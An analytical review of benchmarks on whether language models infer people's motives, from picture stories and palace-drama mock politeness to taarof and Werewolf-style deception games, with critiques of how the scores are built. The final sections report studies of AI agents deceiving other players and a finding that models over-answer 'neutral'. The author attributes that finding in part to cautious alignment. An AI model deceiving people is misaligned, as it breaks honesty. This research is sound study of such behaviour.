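A more direct test took 150 behaviours and removed one, two or three earlier steps of the story, leaving the behaviour, the current picture and the answer options unchanged. This barely changed the average F1 of five models on the practical questions, which was 44.8% with the full story and 44.4%, 44.8% and 44.0% with the shortened versions. The models may not have used the earlier story, as Chung and colleagues roughly conclude, or they may not have needed it for most of the behaviours. The results don't separate status from the other motives, and no people answered the shortened versions. The explanation would look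 much stronger if removing the earlier story sharply lowered people's scores on status but not on eating.

The best model answered every question correctly in only 0.8% of stories, but it is hard to tell whether this means models can't follow a character's motives over time. An average story has sixteen questions, and a model that got each one right 75% of the time, with independent errors, would answer all sixteen correctly only about 1% of the time.

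The second result concerns pairs of consecutive behaviours. The answer key changed between the two behaviours in 70% of pairs. The best model answered all eight questions about a pair correctly 5.5% of the time when the key stayed the same and 0.05% of the time (one pair in 2,131) when it changed. Some of this difference would appear even if the model ignored the story, because a model that repeats its answers can be right both times only if the key stays the same.

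### Rare answers and overlapping labels

How often a motive is the right answer can also affect its score. F1 for a single motive normally depends on how often the model selects it correctly, selects it wrongly and misses it. A hypothetical model might recognise a motive in 70% of the cases where it is present and wrongly add it in 5% of the others. If the motive is present in 200 out of 1,000 behaviours, the model gets 140 right, misses 60 and wrongly adds 40, for an F1 of 74%. If it is present in only 20, the model gets 14 right, misses 6 and wrongly adds 49, for an F1 of 34%. The second score is less than half the first, even though the model is just as good at telling whether the motive is present.

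Rarity could explain the gap between eating and status. The most common of Reiss's desires makes up about 24% of the correct answers, compared with about 6% if all the desires were equally common. Chung and colleagues don't report status's share, so it's unclear how much of its low score comes from rarity.

The labels also overlap. The test groups status with power, honour and vengeance, and a character who takes charge of others might want status, power or honour. Independence, the other one of Reiss's desires on which models score low, is grouped with self-actualisation, although the definition of esteem in Maslow's list also mentions independence. Romance is also closely related to other labels (family, acceptance and social contact), but models score well on it, perhaps because signs of it, such as a kiss, are easy to see.

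Rashkin, Bosselut and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Naive Psychology of Characters in Simple Commonsense Stories*, ran into this problem when they asked crowd workers to label short written stories using the same two theories. Agreement was only about 0.30 for Maslow's needs and 0.24 for Reiss's desires, where 0 is chance. Workers mostly confused desires that belong to the same Maslow need. These figures understate how well people agreed because, as Rashkin and colleagues point out, uneven label frequencies lower this measure. Pairs of workers agreed on whether a Reiss desire was present 91% of the time, but uneven frequencies inflate that number because it is easy to agree that a motive is absent.

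MultivationBench's annotators agreed much more, scoring about 0.8 for Maslow and 0.75 for Reiss on a different agreement measure with a similar scale. They practised on examples first, and a researcher gave them feedback on their first 100 items. This training probably made them more careful. It may also have taught them a shared convention for telling status from power, which the models had to guess.

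The human scores cover whole question types, so they don't show how well people recognise status alone, which would be the most useful figure to have. On the practical Reiss questions, even the three students' combined answer failed to match the key 36% of the time. If their errors are also concentrated on status, then status is hard for both people and models to recognise; otherwise, the models have a specific weakness.

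### Seeing motives that aren't there

A low F1 on status could mean that models miss status motives, or that they attribute them to speakers who don't have them. These errors need opposite remedies, and the scores for individual motives don't show which one is occurring.

Across all motives, most of the stronger models added false motives more often than they missed true ones. Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash did so nearly three times as often. Nemotron Nano 12B, a small model from Nvidia, added more than 31,000 false motives and missed about 7,000 true ones. The answer key contains about 1.1 motives per question, so these counts imply that Nemotron selected about 2.6.

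Chung and colleagues suggest that models keep using cues from earlier in the story that are no longer relevant. That is possible, but the wording of the task may be part of the cause. The instruction is to select all that apply "if multiple motivations are possible", and several motives are nearly always possible, but the answer key has only one in more than 90% of cases. Phi-4-multimodal, which is not one of the more powerful models, had the highest exact-match score overall, at 39.2%. Its F1 was only slightly higher, at 42.8%, which suggests that it usually gave a single answer.

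So telling a model to look for deeper motives could make it worse. It might then attribute a status goal to the manager even if the director had just asked her when anyone first noticed the fault. Chung and colleagues didn't test such an instruction, but in an earlier benchmark, *MOTIVEBENCH*, Yong, Lian and colleagues (2025) found that asking models to reason step by step before choosing a motive or behaviour usually lowered their scores. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o dropped from 80.9% to 76.3%. In the cases they examined, the models sometimes considered too many options and moved away from the answer that most people find obvious. This is only a hint, because reasoning step by step isn't the same as looking for hidden motives, and newer models learn to reason during training.

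### When love was harder than esteem

MotiveBench consists of 200 short written scenarios, each with a description of the main character. Models answer three questions about each scenario: why the character did something, what the character will do given a motive, and what the character will do next and why. Each question has six options, one of them correct, and a model gets credit for a scenario only if it answers all three questions correctly. Yong and colleagues broke down the results of ten models, all from 2024, by Maslow's original five needs.

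| Need | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5 32B | Llama 3.1 70B | Phi-3.5 MoE | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physiological | 85.8% | 88.3% | 84.3% | 80.7% | 78.9% |
| Safety | 83.2% | 86.5% | 82.5% | 80.6% | 77.0% |
| Love and belonging | 77.3% | 76.2% | 69.9% | 64.8% | 68.3% |
| Esteem | 80.0% | 81.6% | 74.8% | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Self-actualisation | 82.8% | 82.2% | 81.4% | 74.4% | 76.5% |

Love and belonging had the lowest average, and esteem scored below it in only three of the ten models. Esteem still scored about seven to nine points below the two most basic needs, so the table doesn't show that social motives are easy to recognise. Surprisingly, self-actualisation scored about as well as safety here but was in the bottom group on MultivationBench. How hard it is to recognise evidently depends a good deal on the test, and the same may be true of status.

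Esteem is also broader than status, since it includes self-respect and confidence. In one esteem scenario, a football blogger in Gujarat spends hours criticising a referee's decision despite threats from rival fans. He might want to be known as a fearless commentator, or he might just think the referee was wrong.

On the MotiveBench questions that asked only for a motive, GPT-4o scored between 94 and 97%, depending on the source of the scenarios. MotiveBench supplies all the context in words, but that probably doesn't help much by itself. When Chung and colleagues replaced the pictures with captions, Grok 4.1 Fast's F1 slipped from 55.0% to 54.0% and o4-mini's from 53.1% to 52.2%. If reading pictures had been the main obstacle, these scores should have risen. A likelier reason for the high MotiveBench scores is that each scenario puts preselected relevant facts in a paragraph, so a model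 doesn't have to work out which details of a long story matter. It can also rely on exactly one option being correct.

Some of the sample questions also favour innocent readings. In one, an astrophysicist stays up late preparing a keynote speech and seems unusually anxious. The correct answer is that she worries about falling short of the audience's high standards, and the answer that she wants to impress her colleagues and friends is marked wrong. But she presumably fears that the audience will think less of her, so the correct answer is also about her image. In another question, one of the wrong answers is that a character wants to regain her academic status. A model that always assumed good motives would get both questions right but would misread many remarks like the manager's. Yong and colleagues found that GPT-4o's errors were often too idealistic. For example, it predicted that a country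 singer would organise a fundraising concert for local causes, when people expected her to write a song.

### Immediate aims and deeper motives

A newer benchmark shows how much answer format can affect scores. *ZenGen* (Ao, Bi and colleagues, 2026) presents SoMBench, which has 3,481 questions in several formats about 284 social scenarios. Twenty models averaged 94.5% on questions with one correct option and 55.6% on questions that required selecting every correct option. The two kinds of question ask about different things, so format may not account for the whole gap. Still, MotiveBench uses the first format and MultivationBench the second, so format rather than motives could explain much of the difference between their scores.

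SoMBench also has two tasks, out of 71, that would allow almost exactly the comparison needed here, but the published results don't give separate scores for them. One task is to recognise a speaker's immediate aim, such as getting information. The other is to place that aim in a hierarchy. For example, someone who asks how to write a résumé wants a particular job, and beyond that a career.

The closest available figure is for inferring a lasting motive from a series of actions, where the twenty models averaged 42.4%. Only one of the 71 tasks had a lower average. In a separate comparison, three models (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash) averaged about 44% on questions about desires and 62% on questions about emotions. This suggests that a model can be better at recognising what people feel than what they want. But the questions about desires cover many motives and preferences,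 and status may be easier or harder to recognise than the rest.

These models are much stronger than the ones tested on MultivationBench, and strength clearly helps overall. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 72.1%, and the small Qwen3-8B scored lowest, with 42.7%. Strength helped less on a task resembling inverse planning, in which models predict an action from a belief and a desire, or infer both from the action. The best score on that task was GPT-5.4's 52.2%, only 15 points above the worst. The low scores are partly deliberate, because about half of SoMBench's questions are rewritten versions that its makers chose largely because they made models fail. The scores therefore can't show how well a current model would recognise status motives in ordinary conversation.

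*ZenGen* also offers evidence on whether models need more of the story. Scenario length made almost no difference to overall scores, but models scored 7.7 points higher on questions about intention when the scenarios were short. Extra material may have distracted the models from the evidence they needed. Longer scenarios can also involve more people and more complicated timelines, which may have made intentions harder to work out.

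## Can models tell what polite or careful wording is meant to achieve?

In *Empresses in the Palace*, one of the Emperor's consorts congratulates a rival who has just become pregnant: "Sister Fucha is truly blessed, with child in just a handful of days." The remark is literally a warm compliment, but everyone in the hall knows that the Emperor has hardly visited Fucha, so it invites them to wonder whether the child is his. The speaker has a status goal, because Fucha would lose some of the standing her pregnancy has given her if they doubted it. She also has a narrative goal, because she is hinting at a different account of how Fucha became pregnant.

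The Empress recognises the remark as an attack and can't bring herself to smile, while a less astute consort hears sincere praise. The way a listener understands a remark is called its uptake. The difference in uptake helps the speaker, because if somebody accuses her of slander, at least one witness can honestly reply that she was being kind.

Linguists use the term "mock politeness" for speech like this, which is polite in form but hostile in purpose. The manager's "I'm glad the team is on it now" may be a mild case. Mock politeness is a hard test for language models because the wording suggests a different goal from the speaker's real one.

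### Four questions about a palace drama

In October 2026, Kang and colleagues published ZhenhuanBench, a test they built from this drama. They matched 1,506 lines of the screenplay with a commentator's explanations and wrote up to four kinds of question about each line.

- **Intent:** what is the speaker really doing? (four options)
- **One listener's conclusion:** what does a named listener privately conclude? (four options)
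- **Every listener's reaction:** how does each person present take the remark? The model answers in its own words, and another language model gives each description 0, 1 or 2 points for how well it matches the answer key.
- **Type:** is the remark genuine politeness, mock politeness or overt impoliteness?

Each prompt lists the characters and their ranks, then gives the scene, which stops before the consequences of the remark become clear. The main results cover 34 models, including a small one that Kang and colleagues trained, on 791 of the 1,592 questions.

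| Model | Overall | Intent | One listener's conclusion | Every listener's reaction | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 73.5% | 73.2% | 79.6% | 58.4% | 89.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 72.3% | 74.5% | 78.8% | 53.3% | 89.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 66.8% | 72.4% | 67.9% | 53.4% | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62.5% | 76.2% | 58.8% | 49.4% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5 | 52.3% | 52.3% | 51.7% | 49.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | 51.0% | 50.4% | 39.0% | 63.2% |
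| GPT-4o mini | 30.8% | 26.8% | 29.6% | 28.3% | 47.2% |

Guessing would score 25% on the first two kinds of question and 33% on the last. GPT-4o mini barely beats guessing on the intent questions, and GPT-5, from 2025, gets about half of them right. GPT-6 Astra gets nearly three-quarters, so newer models are better at this. GPT-4o mini's score may be unfairly low because Kang and colleagues used either it or Claude Haiku 4.5 to find questions that a model could answer from the options alone, then rewrote or dropped them. This removed some of the easiest points for those two models in particular.

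DeepSeek V4 Pro has the highest score on identifying a speaker's intent but does much worse on inferring what a listener concludes. A model can evidently be good at recognizing what a speaker is trying to do and still misjudge who else has noticed.

### Who noticed the insult?

GPT-6 Astra had the best score for describing every listener's reaction, 58.4%, which means it earned about 1.2 of the 2 available points on average. A model that was partly right about every listener would score 50%, so the score isn't the percentage of listeners it got right. It is also hard to compare with the model's 79.6% on questions about a single listener's conclusion, because those questions offer four options and a model can get some right by guessing. The score depends somewhat on the judge, rising to 61.1% when Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the same answers, but the ranking of the models hardly changed.

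Kang and colleagues also tested whether models understood a remark as a whole. For 156 remarks with at least two multiple-choice questions each, they counted how often a model answered every question about a remark correctly. GPT-5 did so for 27.6% of the remarks and got every question wrong for 21.2%. Kimi-K2.6, the best of the six existing models compared, got every question right for 42.9%. Kang and colleagues conclude that models understand a scene coherently less often than their scores on single questions suggest.

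Simple arithmetic suggests, however, that the low consistency follows from the models' ordinary accuracy if most of the remarks have two questions rather than three. GPT-5 averaged 53.2% on these remarks. If a remark has two questions, and getting one right doesn't affect the other, GPT-5 should get both right 0.532 × 0.532 = 28.3% of the time and both wrong 21.9% of the time, which is almost exactly what it did. The same calculation for Kimi-K2.6 gives 42.9%, which is its actual score.

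Surprisingly, the models' right and wrong answers don't cluster by remark. Someone who understands the insult to Fucha should find it easier to work out why the Empress isn't smiling, and someone who misses it should get both questions wrong. But recognising the insult apparently gave the models little help in understanding the listeners' reactions. There could still be some clustering if some remarks had three questions. Kang and colleagues give no consistency figure for GPT-6 Astra.

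### Reading the scene or remembering the drama

People have discussed scenes from *Empresses in the Palace* online for years, so a model might recall what fans say about the line to Fucha without working anything out. To test this, Kang and colleagues replaced the characters' names and titles in 508 questions but kept the dialogue, ranks and relationships the same. They did this twice, with different sets of names.

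When the characters had unfamiliar names, Qwen3.8-Max fell from 67.9% to an average of 58.2%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 61.8% to 58.3%, leaving the two models almost level. Part of Qwen3.8-Max's original score depended on knowing who the characters were, but the drop doesn't measure exactly how much. Unfamiliar names may be confusing for other reasons, and a model that knows the drama well could recognise a scene from its dialogue. Both models still scored far above chance. Kang and colleagues didn't run this check on the two leaders, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.7 Flash.

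Another experiment casts just as much doubt on the idea that models use social context to interpret a remark. On a separate set of 216 questions, Gemma-4-31B scored 65.7% with the full scene and the list of characters and 62.0% without them, a difference of eight questions. Yet the insult to Fucha depends on how rarely the Emperor visits her, which the sentence doesn't mention. Gemma may have remembered such facts, found clues in the answer options, or assumed that compliments in this palace are insults.

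That last assumption would help a model with the same 216 questions, since the speaker's feelings completely contradicted the wording in 92 cases, partly contradicted it in 71, and matched it in only 53. Hidden meanings are much less common in most offices than in the palace, so a model that made the same assumption about the manager's meeting would often mistake sincere thanks for hostility.

Text also leaves out the speaker's face and voice, which could be better evidence. Kang and colleagues tried adding both. With the subtitles cropped out, pictures from the right moment helped models no more than pictures from another scene. A recording of the line raised the score of MiniCPM-o 2.6, a small model, by about three points but did not improve Gemini 2.5 Pro's score.

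The larger difficulty is knowing what a good score would be, because Kang and colleagues report no scores for human readers. GPT-6 Astra's 73.5% measures how often it agreed with one commentator. It would be about as good as devoted fans of the drama if they agreed with the commentator 75% of the time, but far behind them if they agreed 95% of the time.

### Spotting the type without the purpose

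A smaller test from February 2026 produced higher scores. In *The Mask of Civility*, Zhang, Xiang and Liu (2026) asked six models to sort 100 Chinese exchanges into politeness, impoliteness and mock politeness. About 60 were authentic, from sources such as dramas and interviews, and language models wrote the rest. With basic instructions, accuracy ranged from 72% for Qwen-Max to 86% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and Doubao-Seed-1.6, and GPT-5.1 scored 81%. Zhang and colleagues examined the errors of one model, Kimi-K2, in detail and found that it tended to mistake mock politeness for genuine politeness but had little trouble with openly rude remarks.

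Sorting remarks in this way is easier than explaining them, because a model could label two remarks correctly without knowing that their speakers have different aims. In one exchange, a man turns up late to a barbecue and blames the traffic, and a friend says what an honour it is that such a busy man has come at all. The correct label is mock politeness, and it would presumably be the same for the congratulation to Fucha, even though the friend is probably teasing and the consort is trying to ruin someone.

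Some of the labels are also debatable. In another exchange, an interviewer asks an actor who hopes to make a film whether he would mind playing someone ugly, and the actor laughs and says of course not. The answer key labels his reply as mock politeness, but it could easily be a good-humoured response to a cheeky question. Zhang and colleagues don't report how well people do on the test.

They do report that giving models a definition of mock politeness generally helped, but the average gain was only about two points, or two exchanges out of 100. Three models improved, two got slightly worse and one stayed the same. On ZhenhuanBench, Kang and colleagues tried a similar definition on three models, and all three scored 5 to 16 points lower.

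### The right people to compare with

A test of taarof, the Persian system of ritual politeness, includes human scores. In taarof, people make offers they expect others to refuse, and at first refuse offers they mean to accept. For example, an Iranian taxi driver may say "Be my guest this time" at the end of a ride, and the passenger should insist on paying. The driver isn't hiding anything shameful, since both of them know the ritual, but a passenger who takes the words literally will misunderstand their purpose.

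Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025) wrote 450 such scenarios for *We Politely Insist* and had five models from 2024 reply in them. GPT-4 judged whether each reply met Iranian expectations, and its judgements matched human ones on 94% of a sample of 50. Thirty-three people also answered 30 of the scenarios.

| Who replied | Suitable replies where taarof was expected |
|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% |
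| Heritage speakers | 60.0% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% |
| Best model (Llama 3 8B) | 41.7% |

There were only eleven people in each group, but the differences are large. The models did about as well as people from outside the culture, or worse, and made the same kind of mistake, such as thanking the driver warmly and keeping their money. A standard politeness classifier rated 84% of Llama 3's replies as polite or somewhat polite, so courteous wording is weak evidence that a model has understood the exchange.

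The models seem to have failed partly because they didn't apply a convention they had learned. When Gohari Sadr and colleagues translated the scenarios into Persian, DeepSeek V3's score rose from 36.6% to 68.6% and GPT-4o's rose by 33 points, even though the English versions had already set the scene in Iran.

The results also show why it matters that ZhenhuanBench has no human baseline, and why one would need to be designed carefully. Viewers who know the rules of the palace might score twice as high as people who have never seen the drama, so a model could look strong or weak depending on which group it was compared with.

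### The impression that a number makes

Speakers also choose their words carefully when nobody is being attacked. A person whose bicycle has been stolen can tell the insurance agent that it cost "$500" or "about $500". Someone who says "about" might have forgotten the price or might be being cautious. Beltrama, Solt and Burnett (2022), in *Context, precision, and social perception*, list several reasons for being vague, including a lack of knowledge, politeness, protecting one's own face and making things easier for the listener. They suggest that an approximate figure might seem friendly from a scientist talking to a layperson, but incompetent from someone at a train information desk.

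Inferring an image goal requires knowing what impression a wording is likely to make. Mühlenbernd (2026), in *Social Meaning in Large Language Models*, tested whether models know this, using an earlier experiment in which 371 people rated speakers in six everyday situations. People rated speakers who gave exact figures as more competent, knowledgeable, well-prepared and helpful, but also more pedantic. Exact figures generally affected the ratings more when the listener needed them, as an insurance agent does, than when the listener was a friend idly thinking of buying a bicycle. The human data contained ten clear effects.

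GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced the direction of all ten effects. They were less accurate about the effects' strength. Mühlenbernd divided the size of each effect in a model's ratings by its size in people's ratings. If people rate the exact speaker half a point more competent and a model rates them a full point more competent, the ratio is 2. The table shows how far the ratios were from 1 on average, so 0 would be a perfect match. The columns show results for four versions of the prompt.

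| Model | Basic instructions | Example about alternative wordings | Consider knowledge and motives | Both additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.48 | 2.09 | 0.85 | 1.34 |

The effects in Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings were often two or three times as large as those in people's ratings. The prompt in the third column reduced this exaggeration the most. It included a reminder that the same words can come from different motives and states of knowledge, and an instruction to give two or three plausible reasons for the wording before a "balanced" rating. Listing possible reasons resembles the first step of inverse planning.

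It is less clear that the models took that step. The prompt told them to give only a number, so they couldn't include reasons in their answers. Asking for balance may also have pulled ratings towards the middle of the scale, which would shrink exaggerated effects without any reasoning about motives. That would explain why GPT-4o mini, which exaggerated least, didn't benefit. But Claude Sonnet 4 also ranked the items more like people did (the correlation rose from 0.85 to 0.92), and a pull towards the middle is a less obvious explanation for that.

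None of this measures whether models can infer the speaker's goal, because someone like the bicycle's owner may seem competent without having tried to. But errors about impressions could easily lead to errors about goals. Suppose the manager had said "on 4 March" instead of "in March". A model that overestimated how impressive exact dates are would also overestimate how much the date would help someone look far-sighted. It would then be too quick to conclude that she wanted to look far-sighted.

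### Writing for a purpose, and for only some listeners

Models do better when they are given a goal and have to find the words for it. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (Zhao and Hawkins, 2025) reports further results from the polite-feedback experiment described earlier. Judges compared a reply written for the stated goal, such as being kind, with one written for a different goal. They preferred the reply that matched the stated goal about 75% of the time when models had written both and 66% when people had. The models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B) therefore adjusted their wording to the goal at least as clearly as people did.

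People hedged less and complimented more when the work they were judging was better, but the models sometimes kept hedging even when their feedback was positive. Zhao and Hawkins warn that listeners could mistake hedged praise for faint praise, although they didn't test this.

The consort's remark about Fucha requires another skill, because only some listeners were supposed to understand it. In April 2026, Ahuja, Li and Lampinen tested this skill in *Beneath the Surface* with a game modelled on the board game *Dixit*. A player gives a clue about a picture and scores only if some, but not all, of the other players identify it. The models' clues were usually too obvious. For a picture of a many-headed dragon, GPT-5 offered "Too many heads of department". Everyone understood 75% of GPT-5's clues and 59% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

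The stronger models improved when they shared a set of stories with one other player and knew who that player was. They could then allude to a story, and the share of obvious clues fell by 30 to 50%. But they rarely worked out who that player was on their own. When the prompt left this out, Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning showed awareness of it only about 5% of the time, and GPT-5's about 10%, even though both models could look back over the last three rounds.

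Ahuja and colleagues also tested whether models can find a hidden meaning. They generated stories that alluded to 27 historical events without naming the people or places involved. When the prompt cast Gemini 2.5 Pro as a literary critic, it identified the event 26% of the time. The rate rose to 63% when the prompt cast it as a historian and asked for historical connections, and to 73% when the prompt also gave it a reader's name that suited the relevant culture. GPT-5 went from 62% as a critic to 93% as a historian. As with taarof, the models could do much more than they did without a hint.

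There was no human comparison, and newer models may do better. Every story had a hidden meaning, so the results don't show how often a model told to look for one would find one in an innocent story.

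## Can models follow hidden goals in games of deception?

In party games such as Werewolf and Avalon, a secret card assigns each player to one of two sides, and players on the smaller side pretend to belong to the larger one. In Werewolf, all the players vote each day to remove someone, and the werewolves choose a victim each night. The rules therefore give a werewolf an image goal, which is to look like a harmless villager, and a narrative goal, which is to get the others to accept a false account of what happened overnight.

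Researchers like these games because the role cards record part of what a model has to infer. *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026) points out that known roles make it possible to measure precisely how well a model detects deception. Many speakers in the games are innocent, so a model that suspects everyone will also make mistakes.

### Emotion and hidden intent

Lin and colleagues published MISID, a collection of conversations from games of deception, in April 2026. It contains about nine hours of video of 15 people, with around 12 players in each game. Ten models that received only text (the words, plus written descriptions of the players' behaviour) averaged 81.7% on recognising emotion and 34.2% on inferring hidden intent. Gemini 3 Flash, which received the video, had the best hidden-intent score of any model without extra help, at 49.5%.

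The two averages aren't on the same scale, so by themselves they don't show that models can tell how a speaker feels but not what the speaker is after. About 71% of the utterances are labeled "calm", so a program that always answered "calm" would do well on emotion. The table compares the text-only averages with the scores a program could get by always giving the most common answer, assuming that the test has the same mix of labels as the whole collection.

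| Task | Average of ten text-only models | Always giving the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 81.7% | 70.7% ("calm") |
| Subjective or objective | 87.0% | 82.3% ("subjective") |
| Truth or lie | 44.3% | 55.3% ("truth") |
| Hidden intent | 34.2% | No equivalent |

On emotion, the models scored only about 38% of the way from the score for always answering "calm" to a perfect score, and on lies they did worse than a coin flip would.

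However, the lie-detection result may mean very little, because the test seems to be tiny. Lin and colleagues never state its size, but 13 of the 19 lie-detection scores for unaided models are exact multiples of 1/26 (46.15%, for example, is 12 out of 26). That suggests about 26 scored cases, perhaps one for each player in a few games. A model that guessed on 26 cases would nearly always score between 31% and 69%, and most of the models scored in that range. If the test scores players rather than utterances, the share of liars could also be very different from the 45% of utterances that are lies.

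The hidden-intent score is also flawed because it partly depends on whether a model identifies the player's side and lies correctly. Another language model awards the points by comparing the model's explanation with the key facts and reasoning in the answer key, but a cap limits the points if the model got the player's side wrong or misjudged whether the player lied. Suppose a model explained every intent perfectly but misjudged lies 56% of the time, as the text-only models did on average. With an illustrative cap of 30 points, it would score 0.44 × 100 + 0.56 × 30, or about 61 out of 100, losing 39 points because of its errors about lies.

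The scores for individual models fit this explanation. Across the ten text-only models, intent scores have a correlation of 0.88 with lie-detection scores, though the cap alone would produce some of that correlation. Their correlation with emotion scores is only about −0.1. DeepSeek-V3 had the lowest emotion score of the ten (66.9%) and the highest intent score (44.2%), while Qwen3.5-Plus scored 87.3% on emotion and 23.3% on intent. This weak correlation is better evidence than the averages that inferring intent and recognizing emotion are separate abilities, because it doesn't depend on whether one is scored more leniently. It is still weak evidence, since it comes from ten models and so few cases.

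The text-only models averaged 44.3% for detecting lies and 42.5% for explaining them. Lin and colleagues also argue from these scores that models often guess a label correctly without understanding the reasons. The two-point difference isn't evidence for this, because the detection score counts right answers while the explanation score gives partial credit. Three of the ten models scored higher on explanation than on detection.

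Their finding about video is better supported, since all three models tested with both text and video inferred intent better from text. Grok-4-Fast, for instance, scored 40.9% with text and 32.7% with video. Pictures didn't help models with the palace drama either.

### Lies and what the speaker knows

A player can say something false without lying. In One Night Ultimate Werewolf, a player called the Robber can swap cards with someone during the night, so a person who announces "I'm the Seer" may be honestly out of date. Kang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Can MLLMs Read the Room?*, dealt with this by recording who did what each night. (This is a different team from the one that made the palace-drama test.) They labelled 2,360 utterances according to what the speaker knew at that moment:

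- **True:** the statement follows from what the speaker knows.
- **False:** the opposite of the statement follows from what the speaker knows.
- **Neutral:** neither follows, as with guesses, opinions and questions.

Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the labels, and human checkers agreed with 96.6% of those in a sample.

The twelve models tested, all from 2024 and 2025, often answered "neutral" when a statement was definitely true or false. In the novices' games, GPT-4o was right about 74.0% of all utterances but only 27.6% of the true and false ones. Guessing randomly between "true" and "false" would have scored about 50% on these. Claude 3.5 Haiku got 71.7% of all utterances right but just 4.7% of the true and false ones. Llama 3 8B scored much higher on the true and false ones, at 68.5%, but it didn't identify any of the lies.

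Kang, Huang and colleagues attribute the models' "neutral" answers to conservative alignment, the training that makes models cautious. That is plausible, but a model might also answer "neutral" because it can't infer what the speaker knows.

Removing the earlier conversation cut GPT-4o mini's accuracy on true and false statements from 39.4% to 13.4%, whereas removing earlier pictures from MultivationBench's stories had barely changed models' scores. This is probably because a false claim to be the Seer can be detected mainly by comparing it with what other people have said, while a character's reason for picking up a phone is often visible in the current picture. Accuracy on all utterances is a misleading measure of whether context helps. Without the conversation, GPT-4o mini's rose from 66.3% to 72.2%, presumably because it answered "neutral" more often and most talk in these games is neutral.

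The models also had to classify each utterance by its role in the argument. The six commercial models recognised interrogation well, with F1 scores from 72 to 86%, but defence poorly, with scores from 22 to 40%. Questions have an obvious form, but a defence can take almost any form, including a question ("Why would I have done that?"), and recognising one requires seeing that the speaker's position is under threat.

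### Comparing models with strong players

A model that detects every lie might still not know how to respond. *Beyond Survival* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared models' choices with those of the best players on a televised Werewolf show. For decisive moments from more than 80 games, models received the public information available at the time and chose among nine options, one of which described what the winning side's most valuable player had done.

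In one example, player 7 is a werewolf posing as the Guard, a protector of the village. Player 7 argues that if the accused players were really wolves, they would already have won, and dares them to reveal themselves and strike player 11. Like the manager, player 7 is using the same words for different purposes with two audiences. The villagers hear an argument that the accused are innocent, but player 7 is also ordering a hidden partner to reveal himself, which ends the day at once, and to strike player 11.

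Guessing would score 11%. Eight of the 15 models scored below 50% on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 72.0%, but it may have had an advantage because it helped write the questions and options. All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier.

The models were better at choosing persuasive words than at understanding other players. They averaged about 62% on picking a persuasive statement and 59% on strategic judgement, compared with 46% on reasoning about deception and 45% on weighing up alternative actions. Song and colleagues single out deception and alternative actions as the weak points, but role inference, which covers other players' identities and intentions, scored lower still, averaging 44%. The questions may be harder in some categories, so these differences are only a rough guide to the models' relative strengths.

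Song and colleagues then had the models vote and, separately, name the players they believed were on the other side. The scores are on different scales, so they are best compared within each column.

| Model | Voted for the same player as the expert | Identified the opposing side |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 78.2% | 58.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 56.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64.2% | 43.4% |
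| GPT-5 | 61.8% | 61.6% |
| GPT-5 nano | 36.4% | 49.6% |

DeepSeek-R1 voted with the expert far more often than GPT-5 nano did, but it was worse at identifying the opponents. A model can vote correctly for a poor reason, such as going along with the majority.

Other players' speeches may also persuade models to vote badly. When Song and colleagues replaced the speeches with objective summaries, the voting and identification scores of DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash rose by about 7%. But the same change lowered both models' scores on the multiple-choice questions by about 5%, so the original wording evidently misled the models but also gave them useful information.

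Another weakness is that the answer key counts the winning expert's move as correct. Good players sometimes win despite a poor move, and a second expert might disagree with the first, just as a second commentator might have disagreed about the palace drama.

### Winning without understanding the opponent

Early tests of models in these games relied on win rates. In *AvalonBench* (Light, Cai and colleagues, 2023), ChatGPT played for the good side against evil players controlled by fixed rules and won 22.2% of the time. A simple rule-based program in the same position won 38.2% of the time, but that is not enough to show that the program understood its opponents better than ChatGPT did.

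Mirakhor (2026) raises the same doubt about deception, because an agent may win without deceiving the others. His benchmark, AmongUs-X, covers 21 model families and more than 8,700 games based on Among Us, in which hidden impostors sabotage a crew. The agents report their beliefs at fixed points during meetings, so the benchmark can measure whether a player's words changed anyone's mind separately from whether the player won.

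*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, October 2026) showed that hide-and-seek allows an even cleaner separation. In each of 50 rounds, two players choose between two actions. The seeker gains a point if the choices match and loses one if they don't, and the hider gets the reverse. The model's opponents are programs with known rules, so the researchers know how likely the opponent is to choose each action and, for the more sophisticated opponents, what it expects the model to do. They can therefore separately score the points the model wins, its forecast of the opponent's action, and its report of what the opponent expects it to do.

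One simple opponent repeats any choice that wins and changes any choice that loses. It has no beliefs about the other player. A model that Xie and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful choices) earned an average of 38.3 points out of 50 as seeker against this opponent. Against GPT-5.4, it lost an average of 8.6 points a match. So a model can play very well by learning a pattern in its opponent's choices, without inferring beliefs or goals, and the skill can disappear when the opponent changes.

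Other opponents do track what the player is likely to do. When the small model Qwen2.5-7B played seeker against one of these, training it on good moves raised its result from −13.5 points a match to +2.3. A second version of the training also taught it to write down a strategy and a prediction, which improved its play in both roles. Xie and colleagues then used six recorded matches to test how well this second version modeled its opponent. They measured mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the true ones.

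| What the model estimated | Error after training | Error of always answering 50% |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent's next action | 0.131 | 0.052 |
| The opponent's belief about the player | 0.016 | 0.011 |

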